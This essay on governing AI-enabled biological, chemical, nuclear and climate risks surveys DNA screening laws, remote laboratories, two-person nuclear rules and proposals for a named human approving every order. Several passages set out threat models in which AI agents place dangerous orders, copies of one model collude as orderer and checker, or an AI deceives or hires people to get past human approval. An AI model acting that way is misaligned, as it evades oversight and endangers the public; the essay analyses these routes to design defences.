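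In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the European Union. Member states would audit these businesses, which could be fined up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. In *Closing the implementation gap*, Peresson and Stadler (2026) argue that the European Union should act soon and base its rules on an international screening standard published in 2024, before countries settle on incompatible systems.

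The table shows the position in late 2026.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Condition of federal funding, being phased in; bills would make it law for all suppliers | Voluntary guidance; ministers considering a law | Proposed law, not yet adopted |
| Customer verification | Part of the same policy | Part of the same guidance | Part of the same proposal |
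| Automated and remote laboratories | General laws on pathogens and laboratory safety; new rules for DNA-making machines | General laws on pathogens and laboratory safety | General laws on pathogens and laboratory safety |

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding, and mandatory regulation, which are roughly the British, American and proposed European approaches. Suppliers that ignore voluntary guidance risk little except their reputation. Funding conditions and fines give them more to lose, and would matter more if AI agents placed a large share of orders, because those customers would not fear a penalty and deterrence would have to work on the suppliers instead.

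### Laboratories that run themselves

In a remote laboratory, sometimes called a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. An AI agent can be a customer as easily as a person can.

Older laws on dangerous pathogens and genetically modified microbes still apply when a laboratory takes instructions from an AI system, because the duties fall on whoever runs the laboratory. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and the FBI vets the people who have access. In Britain, laboratories must tell the authorities if they hold certain pathogens, and the police can require better security. European Union law requires laboratories to assess the risks of work with genetically modified microbes and to notify national authorities of the work. But legislators had in mind laboratories where the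 scientist who planned an experiment was usually in the building and could answer questions about it.

A remote laboratory could ask its customers the same questions a DNA supplier asks, and it has as much to lose if it helps the wrong customer. It also knows more than the supplier about what the customer wants to do with the material. But a list of experiments of concern would be much harder to write than a list of sequences, and customers may have commercial reasons to keep their purpose secret.

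### RAND's nine strategies

In August 2026 RAND published a report on preventing large biological attacks that use AI. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the report's nine strategies aim to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying. The lead author, Steph Guerra, said most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, and that the nature of the threat called for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches".

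RAND had human attackers in mind, from lone individuals to state-backed groups. The four aims would not all work equally well against an AI system. Disrupting access to materials works about as well as it does against humans. Managing information could keep developers from giving a system the relevant knowledge, but it does not help once the system has it. Guerra suggested tiered access, in which only legitimate scientists could use the biological datasets most open to misuse. The same tiers could apply to developers choosing training data. Detection helps only if somebody can act on a warning. RAND's report includes preparing hospitals and public health services under deterrence, and such preparation does not depend on the attacker fearing anything.

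*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a Federation of American Scientists meeting at which more than 50 experts made a similar division. They sorted safeguards into upstream measures that affect AI models, midstream ones in services such as DNA synthesis, and downstream ones that detect an attack and respond to it. Participants thought upstream safeguards necessary but insufficient, and considered measures outside the model the most practical at present. The case for midstream measures is even stronger when the model is the attacker, because a DNA supplier can reject an order without the model's cooperation, whereas training a model to refuse dangerous requests works only if it behaves as trained.

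### What the checks cost honest researchers

Most people who order synthetic DNA are doing useful work, and some of them need sequences from dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and tests. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a customer is legitimate, and calls cost a major barrier to wider screening. The sum is small compared with the price of most experiments, but suppliers pay it on every order they check and compete with each other on price.

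The benefits of screening seem to exceed its costs. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. No one can measure the benefit of preventing an attack, so the estimate could be badly wrong. But screening would still pay for itself if the true benefit were only 30% as large.

Controls on research itself can do much more harm. The American government suspended 40 projects in 2025 because they might involve dangerous experiments, and 虎嗅网 reports that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading disease that doctors can treat. They remain suspended under the policy of July 2026. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage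 all research into infectious disease. The wording is vague and the penalties are severe, so a cautious university might forbid harmless experiments.

Fear makes institutions overcautious because the person who refuses an experiment loses nothing if a treatment goes undiscovered as a result. A check on materials at least has a definite answer, and a scientist who passes it can get on with the work. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, accordingly include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their goals for DNA security by 2030. They also want public documents to leave would-be attackers unsure how particular providers screen. That is sensible against AI systems too, since a system that plans ahead would have to allow for undisclosed checks.

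### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and has 193 member states. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that use. The ban therefore covers toxic chemicals invented since the treaty was written, including any that an AI system might design.

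The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, which must apply its bans to people and companies on their territory. An AI system is neither a state nor a legal person, so prosecutors would have to look for the people who owned it or knowingly helped it. Other parts of the convention restrict access to the chemicals. No state may hold more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest list, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit factories that governments have declared. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

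Industry uses many precursors, the ingredients from which other chemicals are made, in such large amounts that nobody could check every delivery the way a DNA supplier checks every order. Governments rely more on licences, export permits and records of who bought how much. In Britain, members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons and ingredients for explosives, and sellers must report suspicious purchases. Of these two rules, the duty to report is the one that would still work if an AI agent did the buying, because the seller can be prosecuted. An agent buying for a real factory would be harder to notice than one with no factory behind it, and the people who keep the factory's stock records would be best placed to notice it.

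The OPCW has begun to study how AI affects its work. It held a conference in Morocco in October 2024, funded research projects on how AI could help to implement the convention, and in 2025 formed a temporary working group of scientific advisers. These efforts treat AI as a danger, but also as a tool that inspectors could use. They do not give the OPCW any power over AI developers, since its inspectors have authority over chemicals and the places that make them.

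### Who can order a nuclear strike

Nuclear weapons have the strictest physical controls of any weapon, and most of these controls work by denying access. Guards and vaults protect the warheads. Many American weapons have coded locks, and no single officer is supposed to be able to launch a missile or even be alone with a warhead. An AI system outside the military would face all the obstacles a terrorist group faces, and a terrorist's willingness to die would not help it overcome them.

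The greater danger is that a government might hand part of the decision to AI systems. A two-person rule protects against one person's bad judgement because the other may judge differently. If two officers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a false order, and their errors were independent, both would accept it one time in a million. If copies of a single AI model replaced both officers, they would probably make the same error, and the chance of both accepting the order could be close to 1 in 1,000.

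Some nuclear states have committed in writing to keeping people in charge. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. That November, after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, the White House wrote that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

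In the latest talks, held in Shenzhen in November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI. The Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", without limiting this to weapons. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, so for now Bessent's description is the only evidence of it. The agreement would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

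Even the written commitments depend heavily on trust. The Lima statement was one sentence in a meeting summary, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify it. The statement also does not cover the steps before the decision. If a president has a few minutes to respond and sees only the warnings and options that an AI system has selected, the president formally makes the decision but may have little real choice. The American commitment of 2022 is better in this respect because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order the president gives.

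### Changing the climate on purpose

The best-known form of large-scale climate intervention is to spread particles in the upper atmosphere that would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Published estimates put the initial cost at a few billion dollars a year, which dozens of governments and some companies and very rich individuals could afford. But it would require a fleet of specialised aircraft, airfields, and years of flights, and other countries could see the aircraft and might shoot them down. No AI system could do this today without many people knowing.

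International law on weather and climate modification is weak. A 1977 treaty bans hostile uses of environmental modification that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects on another member state. It has no inspectors, and complaints go to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to refrain from climate interventions that might harm biodiversity, but the request is not binding and the United States has not joined the convention. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert study of the subject at the UN Environment Assembly, but withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree on it. National rules are not much stronger. The United States requires people who modify the weather to report it, and Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering in 2023 only after an American start-up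 had launched balloons there.

Access controls do little to prevent an actor from using aircraft to cool the planet. The main obstacle is the size of the undertaking, which an AI system running a large state's industry would find easier to overcome. It might not need to hide the work if the government had approved the programme as a response to global warming. Once the world depended on the cooling, an abrupt stop would bring back much of the suppressed warming within years. Whoever controlled the aircraft could then threaten to ground them, and an actor indifferent to a ruined environment could make that threat with little risk to itself. Governments could reduce this danger by requiring several countries to run any such programme jointly, so that no one party, human or AI, could stop it alone.

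### A named human for every order

Several proposals address AI applicants more directly. Google DeepMind has developed a way to watermark AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to make DNA suppliers more confident that what they ship is safe. A watermark would show the supplier where a design came from, but not what the customer wants it for, since the washing-powder enzyme would carry one too. As AI designs become normal, the watermark will be most useful to investigators tracing a suspicious order back to the tool and the account that produced it.

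AI systems could also verify customers, which could make checks cheap enough for every supplier. This would work badly if the system checking an order and the system placing it were copies of the same model with the same unwanted goal, because the checker might approve the order to further that goal. For the same reason, two copies would be poorly suited to serve as the two officers who must both authorize a missile launch. A supplier could use a model from a different developer and have its staff decide on flagged orders.

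The most direct proposal is to require a verified, accountable human for every order. If the enzyme company's agent wanted to buy a gene, the research director would have to approve the order by name and take responsibility for the consequences. The order would then come from a party with a large L, even if the agent had little to lose. Existing customer checks already do much of this, because they establish who holds the account. The proposal would also make a person responsible for each order.

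Approving every order could burden a laboratory that relies on AI agents. If an agent placed 200 orders a week and a scientist spent three minutes on each, the approvals would take ten hours. A tired scientist might start approving orders without reading them, and the signature would then provide little assurance. A better rule would require a named person for every account and careful review only of orders that the supplier flags. If the supplier flagged 2% of orders, the scientist would review four a week and could spend half an hour on each.

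An AI system could try to get around controls that rely on an accountable human by hiring someone to fill that role or by deceiving the person who does. Punishment works quite well against hiring. A person who considers a prison sentence as bad as losing $2 million, and expects a 25% chance of one, would not knowingly approve an illegal order for less than $500,000. An AI-controlled actor with enough money might pay that, but it would have to find someone willing, and anyone who refused could go to the police.

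Deception is the harder problem. A person who believes that an order is lawful sees no risk in it and might approve it for a day's wages. A longer sentence would not deter them, because they do not expect to be sentenced. But the law can punish carelessness as well as intent. If officials audited one approval in ten and fined people $50,000 for approving an order without making the required checks, skipping the checks would cost $5,000 on average, and most people would spend an afternoon asking questions to avoid that risk. They might still believe false answers. Separate questions from the supplier and a biosafety officer would make the deception more likely to be discovered, provided that they did not all rely on the same documents from the same agent.

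Such rules would also punish some honest people who were unlucky or badly trained, and a small laboratory might give up useful work to avoid the risk. 王 reports that Gronvall considers screening necessary but "one of many tools", and thinks governments should also spend more on vaccines and hospitals.

All of these controls depend on the AI system needing something from someone else. The enzyme company could eventually replace its technician with a robot, its purchasing department with an agent and its biosafety officer with software, and the supplier could do the same. Each change would save money and remove a person who could have noticed a problem and refused to go along. Regulators could require a person to decide at a few points, such as whether to release a flagged order or start work with a dangerous pathogen, even after machines could do the rest. But an actor that made its own DNA,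 chemicals and machines would not have to ask anyone for them, so people would have to stop it by other means.
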